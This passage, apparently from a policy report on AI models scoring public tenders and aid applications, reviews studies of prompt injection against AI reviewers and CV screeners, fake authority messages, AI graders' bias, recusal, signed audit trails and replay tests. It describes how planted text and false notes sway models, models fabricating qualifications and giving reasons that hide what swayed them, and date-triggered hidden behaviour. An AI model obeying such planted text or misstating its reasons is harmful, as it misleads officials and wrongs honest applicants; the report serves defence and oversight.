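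An attacker can also use a hidden instruction to harm someone else. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid an instruction to reject in 484 papers that a conference had accepted. When the instruction was in English, Llama 3, a small open model, lowered its scores by an average of 6.16 points on a ten-point scale. The same instruction in Arabic made almost no difference. A bidder could try this against a competitor if it could get text into the competitor's file, perhaps through a complaint or a reference. Because the effect varied by language, tests in English may not predict how a model handles tenders in Albanian or Kazakh.

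### Job applications

Recruitment is the closest match to a tender, because the candidates compete. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how two models ranked ten made-up CVs for an IT support job. When all ten were equally good, adding "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate", which contains no instruction, to one CV moved it up about four places with DeepSeek V3.2 and improved its rank in 86% of rounds. With GPT-4o mini, the same sentence improved the CV's rank in only 7% of rounds, but an instruction to rank the candidate above everyone else did so in 60%.

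The researchers then gave five of the candidates ten years of experience and the other five five years. An instruction planted in one of the weaker CVs moved it up 6.5 places on average with DeepSeek V3.2. If the model otherwise ranked the five weaker candidates in the bottom half, their average place was eighth, so the manipulated CV typically finished first or second.

In tests with DeepSeek V3.2 and equally good CVs, planted text gave almost no advantage once about 80% of the CVs contained it. This effect offers little protection in a tender with four bidders, because only one of them may cheat. In an aid scheme that pays everyone who qualifies, applicants do not compete, so one person's planted text does not cancel another's.

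Liu and colleagues found that a fake message from someone in authority worked better than older tricks. In their CV test, GPT-4.1 shortlisted the candidate 29% of the time with the best older trick and 98% of the time with a message supposedly from the people doing the hiring. In a road tender, the equivalent would be a note in the annex, supposedly from the finance ministry, stating that the firm had already passed its safety check. Such a note combines an order with a false fact, and a filter for blunt commands could easily miss it.

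Manipulated documents can also distort the reasons a model gives. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, hid an instruction in a supermarket cashier's CV to recommend the cashier for a data science job, then gave the CV to two versions of Qwen 3 30B. The standard version invented technical skills, which a recruiter could have checked against the CV. The version trained to reason step by step argued that the cashier, a native German speaker, would fit in well at an office in Mannheim, which is harder to refute because it contains no false fact. When the hidden instruction was more convoluted, however, the reasoning version's output revealed the manipulation by stating that it had "reframed" a weakness. Wirth describes individual outputs and gives no success rates.

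### Whether newer models resist better

In the grading trials, newer models resisted plain orders much better than older ones, but this resistance does not reliably extend to other attacks. GPT-5.2's grades barely changed in those trials. GPT-5.6, a newer model, gave the result the attacker wanted 61% of the time on average across four tasks when it received the fake messages used by Liu and colleagues, compared with 8% when there was no attack. The two experiments differ too much to show that GPT-5.6 is the weaker model.

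In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an outside test by the company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* disagreed with the reassuring tone of the Mythos 5 safety report and concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both accounts could be accurate if Mythos 5 improved on one test and got worse on others.

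So far the evidence fits the pessimists' prediction better, since success rates have fallen for old attacks and jumped again for a new one. But the optimists only need the rate to be low enough that an office makes fewer bad decisions with the model than without it.

### A thousand applications

Suppose an aid office receives 1,000 applications and 20 of them, or 2%, are manipulated. Nobody knows the real rate for public aid, so this example uses about twice the rate of hidden text in CVs, which leaves some room for false claims in visible text. The table applies the rates from the municipal experiment to these applications and shows the results before any officer has checked the files.

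| | No defence | Filter only | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations, out of 20 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Honest files with at least one error, out of 980 | 191 | 191 | 402 |
| Honest applicants wrongly refused, if one faulty file in ten leads to a refusal | 19 | 19 | 40 |
| Total wrongful outcomes | 22 | 20 | 41 |

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, because the researchers did not report how many errors would have led to an applicant being refused aid. The conclusion does not depend much on it. Compared with no defence, the full set prevents about 2.7 successful manipulations but causes errors in 211 more honest files. If a wrongful refusal is as bad as a successful manipulation, the full set does more harm than good if more than about one in 78 of those extra errors leads to a refusal. On these figures, the filter alone is the better choice.

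If all 20 cheats wanted only money, and not to misdirect files or learn the office's rules, an average of about 0.9 of the 20 would succeed without defences and 0.8 with all three. The markers would then greatly disadvantage honest applicants while stopping almost no cheating. If the cheats found a method that worked as often as the fake messages did against GPT-5.6, 12 of the 20 would succeed.

### What nobody has measured

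No public body has published an attack success rate for a system in live use. The municipal assistant was a prototype. The CVs came from real applicants, but Zhang and colleagues had no record of the hiring decisions. People have tried to manipulate AI tools in real court cases, but isolated attempts do not establish a success rate.

There is also no common scale for comparing manipulation with bribery. Researchers make thousands of attacks and count how many work, but nobody has a similar count of bribe offers, because an officer who quietly turns one down leaves no record. A fair comparison would use the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. If 20 applicants in 1,000 manipulate their files and 5% succeed, the AI system makes one wrong decision. A human officer who received 20 bribe offers would have to refuse 19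 to do as well. But planting text costs almost nothing, so attempts could easily become more common. With 200 attempts, the same 5% success rate would produce ten wrong decisions, as many as a human officer would make by accepting half of 20 bribe offers.

An agency could measure how often manipulated documents change its AI system's decisions by slipping test files with known correct answers into the live system. Some files should be honest, some should contain instructions to the AI, and some should contain false facts. Human officers working without AI should process the same files. After each update, the agency would pay people to invent new attacks. Optimists would expect the attacks' success rate to stay low from one round to the next and honest applicants to fare no worse than they do with human officers, while pessimists would expect the rate to climb back up each time the attackers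 change their methods. Comparing this rate with how often human officers take bribes would be harder, because the agency would have to offer fake bribes to its own staff.

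## Recusal when the decision-maker is a model

Edi Rama's joke that Diella has no cousins implies that recusal becomes pointless once software evaluates the bids. If so, a bid's score should not depend on who submits it or which tool wrote it. Critics expect a model to favour some bidders even without a motive, because its supplier has a stake in the result or because of how a bid is written. Others accept this but would correct the model's bias instead of removing it from the decision.

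### How judges and public buyers step aside

A recusal rule needs someone to declare an interest, a test of whether the interest matters, and a substitute to take over. Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code requires American federal judges to keep track of their own finances and to withdraw from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". The test is how things would look to a reasonable outsider who knew the facts, so nobody has to prove that the judge is biased. Owning even one share in a company that is a party normally disqualifies the judge, and another judge then hears the case.

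Article 24 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires EU member states to ensure that public buyers prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest in procurement. It covers staff of the buyer, or of an outside company handling the procurement for it, who run a tender or may influence its outcome and who have a financial, economic or other personal interest that "might be perceived to compromise their impartiality". An AI supplier's engineers might therefore fall under the article, but the model would not, because it is not a member of staff.

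The definition is a minimum, so a country could extend it to software. The EU could also do so in the new procurement law that the European Commission proposed on 9 September 2026 (Jones Day, *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*). Article 24 will still matter for some time, because the new law would not apply until two years after it entered into force (Loyens & Loeff, *From three Directives to one Regulation*).

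### An interest without a motive

A judge who owns shares in a company has a motive to rule in its favour. A model has no such motive, but under the appearance test it should still be recused if an outsider would have good reason to distrust its decision. For an AI official, a workable definition of an interest is any fact unrelated to the merits that is likely to bias its output towards one party, or any gain that one of its controllers would make from a particular outcome.

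The appearance test suits models because outsiders cannot inspect how a company trained them. But if applied loosely, it would disqualify every model, since almost every large bidder buys something from Microsoft or Google. The rule has to distinguish a stake in the contract from an ordinary business relationship.

### When the supplier is also a bidder

Suppose Albania one day uses Diella to score technical offers and invites bids to store its ministries' data. Microsoft bids against Amazon and a local data centre. Because Diella relies on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft would be hosting the system that scores its own bid. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI.

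A human evaluator who worked for Microsoft would have to withdraw even without evidence of bias. The same should apply to OpenAI's models, although there is no evidence that they favour Microsoft. The supplier can update the model between tenders. The host might also be able to read its rivals' bids, unless the contract and the encryption prevent it. A declaration would have to cover more than the bidder's name, because Microsoft might sell through an Albanian reseller.

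SKAI, which sits on the Kazakh fund's board, already has such a tie because it runs on a supercomputer that Kazakhtelecom developed. If the board votes on an investment in Kazakhtelecom, SKAI should recuse itself, as a human director employed by Kazakhtelecom would.

A model might also favour the AI industry as a whole without anyone arranging it. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested for CV screening marked down candidates who were sceptical of AI, although their CVs were professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight. If the same happened in a tender, a firm offering human road inspectors could lose points to one offering AI inspection. Switching to another company's model might not help, because that company sells AI too.

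### A preference for AI-written text

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to scoring bids. For each of eight research projects, one human researcher and three AI models each wrote a one-page proposal from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, then scored all 32 proposals from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

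The human reviewers gave the human proposals an average score of 3.52 and the AI proposals 3.51. Claude gave them 3.59 and 4.47, and ChatGPT gave them 3.47 and 4.41. Both AI reviewers preferred the AI proposal in every project, while the human reviewers preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects.

The gap between the scores of AI and human proposals was widest for clarity and structure, where AI proposals scored close to 5 and human ones 3.75. It was smaller for whether the methods suited the goal, which suggests that presentation accounts for much of the gap. The AI reviewers may still have noticed real strengths that the human reviewers missed, especially since the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. Eight human proposals are also a small sample, and a full bid contains far more checkable detail than a single page.

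Neither AI reviewer favoured its own maker's model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found a similar result in older data from an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with only 36% for people. A model's preference for its own text over other models' text added just 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

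*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models favoured their own answers over others of similar quality. Eight did, nine favoured the other answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 31 percentage points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 23 points less often. A town therefore has to test the model it uses rather than assume that the model favours itself.

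*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which all the applicants used AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of those models scored the letters on a ten-point scale. When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

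Small advantages can still change who gets through. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates per job lost their places because of the difference in writing tools, in addition to about two who would have lost them anyway because of noise in the scoring. Measurable features of the text, such as how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, accounted for nearly all of the preference.

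The preference for AI-written text thus held for some of the best models on general release in mid-2026, though developers have released stronger ones since. The most dramatic hiring figures are older and come from *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). In it, Xu, Li and Jiang calculated that candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Their experiment used models such as GPT-4o, so those percentages may not apply today.

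### When the supplier earns money from refusals

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing AI review of treatments prone to waste or fraud. The pilot is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, started it on 1 January 2026 and plans to run it until the end of 2031. It covers six states, each with one private technology company handling the reviews, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

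These companies earn money when they refuse a request. CMS's undated *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refusal on average Medicare spending on the treatment in that region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator* describes this as a departure from laws on prior authorisation, which generally restrict payment based on coverage decisions.

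CMS has limited the incentive. A clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays to handle resubmissions but gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment. It earns nothing from a refusal that is reversed on resubmission or appeal, and CMS can cut its payments or remove it from the pilot for poor accuracy.

The payment scheme still favors refusal. Suppose a refusal earns $200 and 30% of wrongful refusals are later reversed. A wrongful refusal then earns $140 on average, before handling costs and any cut for inaccuracy, while an approval earns no such payment. (CMS's document does not give the actual percentage.) Losing the fee after a successful appeal does not address wrongful refusals that patients never appeal, so the audits have to provide most of the deterrent.

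American courts would not let a judge's pay depend on the verdict. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a village mayor who had received $12 in costs that he would not have got for an acquittal. Recusal would not solve the problem in WISeR, because the company has the same financial interest in every case. The remedy is to change the contract, for example by paying a flat fee per file whatever the decision. Similarly, a town should not pay its AI supplier a share of the savings on a tender, since that would reward the supplier for favouring the cheapest bid.

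### A working rule

A model cannot reliably declare its own ties, so its controllers have to. Before a tender opens, the supplier would declare who owns it, how it gets paid and who hosts the model. Once the bids are in, the supplier and the town's own staff would check the names of bidders and subcontractors against those declarations. Bidders would also declare their ties to the supplier, which makes it harder for either side to hide a connection.

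The model would have to withdraw if one of its controllers were a bidder or subcontractor, owned a substantial share of one, or stood to receive money from the contract. A bidder that merely uses the supplier's office software would not trigger the rule. A supplier paid according to outcomes would be ineligible for every tender until its contract changed.

The town needs a numerical test of whether the evaluator's preference for AI-written text could have decided the result. It could take old bids written by people, have several models rewrite them without changing any facts, and measure how much the evaluator's scores rise. Let t be a high but realistic value of that rise. If the leading bid leads every other bid by more than t, the preference alone is unlikely to have decided the result. If the lead is smaller, people should score the quality of all the bids. The town does not need to know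 which bidders used AI, because the test assumes the worst case, in which only the leader did.

The town would test models from different developers in advance, and the substitute would come from that pool. An outside body would remove any model with ties to a bidder, then draw one of the rest at random to score every bid.

Sometimes no model in the pool will be free of ties. Courts in this situation apply a "rule of necessity", which lets judges hear a case despite a conflict of interest. The US Supreme Court used it in 1980 to decide a case about federal judges' pay, in which every available judge had an interest. A town needs that exception less, because it can ask people to score the bids. It should not disqualify a model merely because bidders used it to write their bids, or there might soon be no evaluator left. If all the bidders used good AI tools, much of the advantage would cancel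 out.

### Three bids for a records system

Suppose the town from the road tender now wants a digital records system and receives three bids at the same price. One bidder, a reseller, would store the records in the cloud of the town's AI supplier. The supplier would earn money from the contract, so the town's usual evaluator has to withdraw. The pool contains three other models. One model's developer is a subcontractor of the second bidder, a software house, so that model drops out too. The regional audit office draws one of the remaining two.

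In the town's tests, t was 0.9 points on a five-point scale, about the same as the gap in the experiment with research proposals. The third bidder, a local firm, wrote its bid without AI.

| Bidder | Wrote the bid with AI | Quality on the merits | Substitute model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Yes | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Software house | Yes | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Local firm | No | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The town sees only the last column, in which the software house leads the local firm by 0.6 points. Because the lead is less than 0.9, people score all three bids. If they judge the merits correctly, the local firm wins. Without the numerical test, the town would have replaced its evaluator, complied fully with the recusal rule and still picked the wrong firm.

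When t is this large, the rule would require people to score most tenders, because few have a winner that leads by 0.9 points out of 5. The town would save much more work if it could reduce the model's preference for AI-written text.

### Repairing the model instead

There is a good argument for correcting or replacing a biased model instead of recusing it. Engineers can change a model's instructions or training, whereas a judge cannot remove a friendship with one of the parties. Recusal also leaves the fault in place for the next tender. Yang and colleagues reduced models' preference for their own answers by an average of 31.5% by making them compare two answers separately on accuracy, logic and three other criteria. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore where a CV came from, or combined several models' votes, and cut their preference for their own text over human writing by 17% to 63%.

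If the same reductions applied to the records tender, t would fall from 0.9 to somewhere between 0.75 and 0.33. A lead of 0.6 would be large enough to trust at 0.33 but not at 0.75, so the town would have to repeat its tests after the repair to find the new value of t. Showing the evaluator more hard evidence may also help, as adding the CV did in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues.

Repair works less well when the model's supplier has a stake in the contract. The supplier would probably carry out the repair itself, and ordinary tests can miss a preference that appears only under certain conditions. Even if the model were fair, a losing bidder could not confirm it. Withdrawing the model from that one tender causes little disruption and requires no proof of bias. Recusal is therefore better for ties to a particular bidder, while repair or a new contract is better for faults that affect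 every case.

### Tests on past tenders

A public buyer could test whether suppliers' ties affect a model's scores by rerunning old tenders in which an AI company or its partner was a bidder. The company's own model and several unconnected models would score the same bids. If the company's model consistently ranked its maker's bid higher than the others did, the critics would have evidence of actual bias, not just the appearance of it. If it did not, Rama's view would gain support, though the test could not rule out a later change to the model.

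The same buyer could measure the preference for AI-written text by having models rewrite real bids, and repeat the test whenever it adopted a new model. To test the effect of payment by outcome, CMS could pay some WISeR companies a flat fee, then have independent doctors judge how many refusals were wrong in each group. Counting successful appeals would not be enough, because many patients with a good case may never appeal.

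## What an audit trail of an AI decision can prove

Supporters of AI officials expect them to be easier to audit than people, because a computer can store everything it read and every score it gave, and can repeat the evaluation on request. Critics reply that the record of a manipulated decision may look normal, and that the controllers with the most to hide often keep the records. Economists have measured how audits affect human officials, and their results show which parts of an audit still work on an AI.

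### Village roads and Brazilian mayors

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before work began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of the villages that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

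Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Olken's team also collected local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with the village's accounts. About 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Most estimates of the reduction are eight or nine percentage points, though one is nearer five.

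The threat of the audit seems to have mattered more than what the auditors did once they arrived. Missing spending fell by a similar amount where the auditors came only after construction, when it was too late to put more gravel in the road. They reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or tender papers, and would not have proved theft in court. Some corruption may also have shifted to forms the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

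Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. Those with an earlier audit had 7.9% fewer corrupt acts, but no measurable reduction in mismanagement. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, 20% more likely. In the paper's model, 72% of the fall in corruption came from the legal consequences that mayors expected.

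The effect looks weaker on unelected staff than on mayors, who face voters as well as prosecutors. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied the same audits and found that the only short-run improvement among bureaucrats was in managerial practices. That improvement lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities.

### Deterrence, detection and correction

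An audit can deter an official, detect a bad decision and lead someone to correct it. Audits do not deter a model, so if Albania announced that it would check every tender Diella scored, the scores would stay the same. That is a serious loss, because deterrence accounted for most of the audits' effect in Indonesia and apparently in Brazil too. Audits can still deter bidders and controllers. But the controllers are mostly civil servants and engineers, who resemble Ferrali and Kim's bureaucrats more than mayors, so a town should not count on a large effect.

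Better detection could make up for some of this. The Indonesian auditors often had no receipt to examine, whereas software can save every input and output automatically. Repairing a fault in a shared model also does more than replacing one dishonest evaluator, because the repair protects every later tender that uses the model.

Better official audits may weaken monitoring by people outside government. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed Olken's experiment, which had also encouraged some villagers to monitor the spending themselves. It found that the encouragement greatly reduced missing money in villages without a promised audit, but had no effect in villages with one. Losing bidders might likewise stop looking for favouritism if a town told them a machine had certified every score, though nobody has tested this.

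### A signed bundle for each application

Record-keeping duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, can require an agency to keep logs, but a log is poor evidence if the people under suspicion can edit it. Kemal Bicakci, of Istanbul Technical University, proposes a way around this in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. A model scores grant applications, a human panel makes the decision, and each score comes with evidence that an outsider can check. The process has five steps:

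1. *Fingerprint the original file.* The agency computes a hash, a short string that software derives from the file's contents. Changing one comma produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same one.
2. *Strip the file to visible text.* Software discards hidden layers, comments and invisible characters, keeps what a person would read, and computes a hash of this version too.
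3. *Record what looked suspicious.* If the software finds "assign maximum score" in a hidden field, for example, it notes this in a report that stays with the application.
4. *Run an approved model in sealed hardware.* The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot look inside. At launch, the processor computes a hash of the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the software, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier compares this hash with a manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency has already published. This check is called remote attestation.
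5. *Sign the bundle.* The sealed hardware combines the hashes of the file, the stripped text, the model's full input and its output with the time and the output itself. It signs the whole bundle with a key created inside the sealed area for that session. The bundle then goes into a log in which any later change or deletion would be detectable.

Suppose an administrator in the road tender cut the weight of the safety record from thirty points to five on the morning of the evaluation. The hash of the scoring rules would no longer match the manifest, and an auditor could detect the mismatch without seeing the rules. A signed bundle could also show whether SKAI, the Kazakh fund's AI board member, produced the votes that somebody presumably entered for it on absentee ballots.

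### Which threats the bundle covers

Bicakci lists six threats. The design deals best with insiders who tamper with the process after the agency has approved it.

| Threat | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants tailor proposals to the model's habits | The model and rules stay secret | Applicants can learn from past results |
| Applicants plant instructions | Software strips hidden text and records suspicious passages | New hiding places and wordings |
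| An insider changes a score afterwards | The signature no longer matches | Theft of the signing key |
| The agency runs the wrong model or rules | The hash does not match the manifest | A faulty manifest |
| Someone removes damaging content before the model reads the file | An auditor can compare the original with the stripped version | Tampering with the first log |
| The hosting company spies on the model or rules | The hardware encrypts its memory | Flaws in the chip, or clues such as timing |

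The design offers limited protection against planted instructions. Stripping a file leaves visible attacks in place, and these worked more often than hidden ones in the municipal aid experiment. The design also scans for phrases that resemble commands, but this would miss content substitution, which contains none.

The manifest also leaves room for corruption. If an official writes a slanted rule before the agency approves the manifest, the hardware will certify that the model applied that rule correctly. Bicakci recognises that an agency has a conflict of interest when it manages its own manifest, and would prefer an independent body to do it.

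Because a model's scores can vary from run to run, a dishonest operator could score a friend's bid ten times and file only the best result, with a valid signature. To prevent this, a town would have to fix the number of runs per bid in advance and log every run, including failed ones.

Even when everything works, remote attestation proves only what ran. Bicakci notes that it does not certify a good decision, since a biased model or a foolish rule still produces a valid bundle. The design also relies on the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model, would avoid that reliance, but Bicakci considers such proofs far too slow for large language models. The proposal includes no working system and no measurements of speed or cost.

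### Replaying a decision

A town's auditor can rerun an AI evaluator on the same bid with a suspicious sentence removed, or with another company's name on it, and compare the scores. This is called replay, and each altered version is a counterfactual test. It works because the model can start afresh each time. It wouldn't work with a human evaluator, who can't forget the sentence before scoring the bid again.

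*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used the method on six older models that had to choose the better of two texts. The researchers labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. When the texts were answers to factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first text by 30 percentage points. An auditor who read only the verdicts would have had no reason to suspect that the date had affected them.

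*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect attacks on an AI grader by changing the answer key instead of the submission. The attacks merely reworded the question as an answer, and they fooled GPT-4o 96% of the time. The model then marked each answer again using a deliberately false key. An honest answer fails the second marking, so an answer that passes both times is probably an attack. With this check, GPT-4o sorted correct answers, wrong answers and attacks with 96% accuracy, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 75%.

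A town could adapt this test by scoring a road bid on harbour-building experience. A high score would suggest that something in the bid was overriding the criteria. The test would miss a false claim about road safety, because it would not raise the harbour score.

### Why identical runs give different scores

Replay is convincing only if the results from two versions differ more than the results from two runs of the same version. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer every time.

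Running an AI model again on the same input often does not reproduce its original output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, and attributes this to changing load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can affect how the computer rounds its sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then differs.

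Engineers can prevent this, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines' fix reduced the 80 texts to one, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That seems acceptable for a tender, where nobody needs the score within seconds. A town that rents a model through the internet may not be able to apply such a fix.

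How much the scores vary depends on the model and the task. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark 15 Thai bar exam answers three times each at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus's marks barely varied, while the standard deviation averaged 0.25 marks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

AI marks vary more between runs for essays than for structured questions, and the quality section of a bid is closer to an essay. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), 89% to 94% of marks for structured physics questions were identical across five runs. For essays, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no script the same total in all six runs, and the totals had a standard deviation of about three marks.

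In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an unchanged evaluation moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. An agency might therefore see a stable average even though chance decided some applicants' cases.

Repeating a run reduces noise but does not correct bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, concludes that replication "sharpens a biased estimate". On the physics essays, the model's rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 from run to run, but only about 0.1 with the human ranking.

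### A suspicious note in the road tender

Suppose the winning bid for the road contract included a note, supposedly from the finance ministry, stating that the firm had passed its safety check. A losing bidder complains. The auditor runs four versions of the bid five times each, the minimum that *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends for model rankings, and gets these invented safety scores out of ten:

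| Version of the bid | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 7.8, 8.1, 7.9, 8.3, 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Without the note | 6.3, 6.6, 6.4, 6.9, 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Without a harmless passage of the same length | 8.0, 7.7, 7.9, 8.1, 7.8 | 7.9 |
| With a rival's name | 8.2, 7.9, 8.3, 8.0, 8.1 | 8.1 |

If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and n is the number of runs of each version, a difference d between two averages is unlikely to be chance when

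d > 2σ√(2/n)

Here σ is about 0.2 and n is 5, so the threshold is about 0.25. The note raised the score by 1.5, far above the threshold. The effect of the name, 0.1, is small enough to be noise. Removing the harmless passage also made little difference, so the score didn't fall without the note just because the bid was shorter.

Safety counts for 30 of the 100 points in the tender, so 1.5 points on the ten-point safety score are worth 4.5 points overall. If the firm won by three points, it would have lost without the note. If it won by six, it would have won anyway, though the town would still want to know who wrote the note.

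The replay does not show that the note was false, because removing a genuine certificate would lower the score just as much. Someone still has to ask the ministry whether the note is genuine. Without that check, an honest firm could lose a contract because its best evidence raised its score.

If the scores were noisier, with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a half-point effect would take about 32 runs of each version. If an auditor removed 40 passages one at a time, about two would also cross the threshold by chance on average, so the auditor should repeat the test on those that cross it before accusing anyone.

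### When replay fails

Replaying a decision requires the original model. If the supplier has retired that version by the time a losing bidder appeals, running the bid on its successor shows only what the new model would do. A town that runs a model on its own computers can keep a copy, but one that rents access depends on the supplier to keep that version available.

The audit trail must also include everything else the model read. If the system fetched a page from a trade website during the evaluation and the owner has since edited it, the auditor can't reproduce the decision, and a bidder who planted a flattering report there could delete it. The town therefore has to save a copy of each page when the system fetches it. A signed bundle that includes a hash of the full input lets the auditor confirm that the saved material is what the model received, but the town still needs the copies because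 nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

Researchers have trained models with hidden behaviour that depends on the year in the prompt, so replaying a decision with today's date might miss such behaviour.

A careful bidder can make replay misleading. If the bid repeats the same false claim in three places, removing one of them may leave the score unchanged, and the auditor might conclude that the claim was harmless. The auditor has to find all three and remove them together.

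### How much a model's stated reasons are worth

A losing bidder will probably receive the model's written reasons before anyone replays the decision. These reasons are useful for finding errors. If they give a firm's experience as ten years and its bid lists four, the losing bidder has grounds for an appeal. But the reasons are weak evidence of what caused the score.

In the experiment with dates, GPT-4o never mentioned the labels in its reasons. Two other models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned them about half the time when judging factual answers, but the labels still swayed their verdicts by 37 and 32 points respectively. An honest-looking explanation therefore did not guarantee a fair verdict. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but they do not necessarily show more of their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's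 AI Security Institute, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) both warn that overseers will find it harder to rely on a model's visible reasoning.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a way to make a model's stated reasons more useful. They first showed that misleading labels could change both how a model ranked two summaries and how it explained the ranking. They then made the model write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before it stated a preference. The model could not edit these notes afterwards and had to base its scores on them alone. This markedly reduced the labels' influence.

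A town could use the same procedure for bids. An auditor could look up each quotation and see which passages to remove when replaying the decision. The notes might still leave out what influenced the model, so the auditor should treat them as leads.

### Publishing the scoring rules

Bicakci wants to keep the model and the detailed scoring rules from applicants, who could otherwise write for the model instead of proposing good research. The concern is reasonable because a bidder with the exact prompt can test hundreds of phrasings before submitting one. But procurement rules require an agency to publish its award criteria in advance, and secret scoring rules would make it harder to spot the kind of tailoring investigators suspect in the AKSHI case.

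If the prompt is secret, an administrator can also sell it to one bidder, giving that firm an advantage over rivals who have to guess what it says. No bidder has this advantage if all of them can read the prompt. A secret prompt may also leak without an insider's help, as the assistant's internal rules sometimes did in the municipal aid experiment.

The best compromise is probably to publish different parts at different times. Before bids arrive, the town would publish the criteria and their weights, along with a hash of the full prompt and the model version. At that stage, an independent auditor would check the full prompt for slanted wording. After the award, the town would release the prompt to the losing bidders, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. The town would then have to write and test new wording for the next tender.

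This protects against carefully tailored bids only for a while, because bidders will learn what the town's prompts have in common. A system that is safe only while its prompt stays secret is therefore not safe enough to score bids.

### A trial with planted cases

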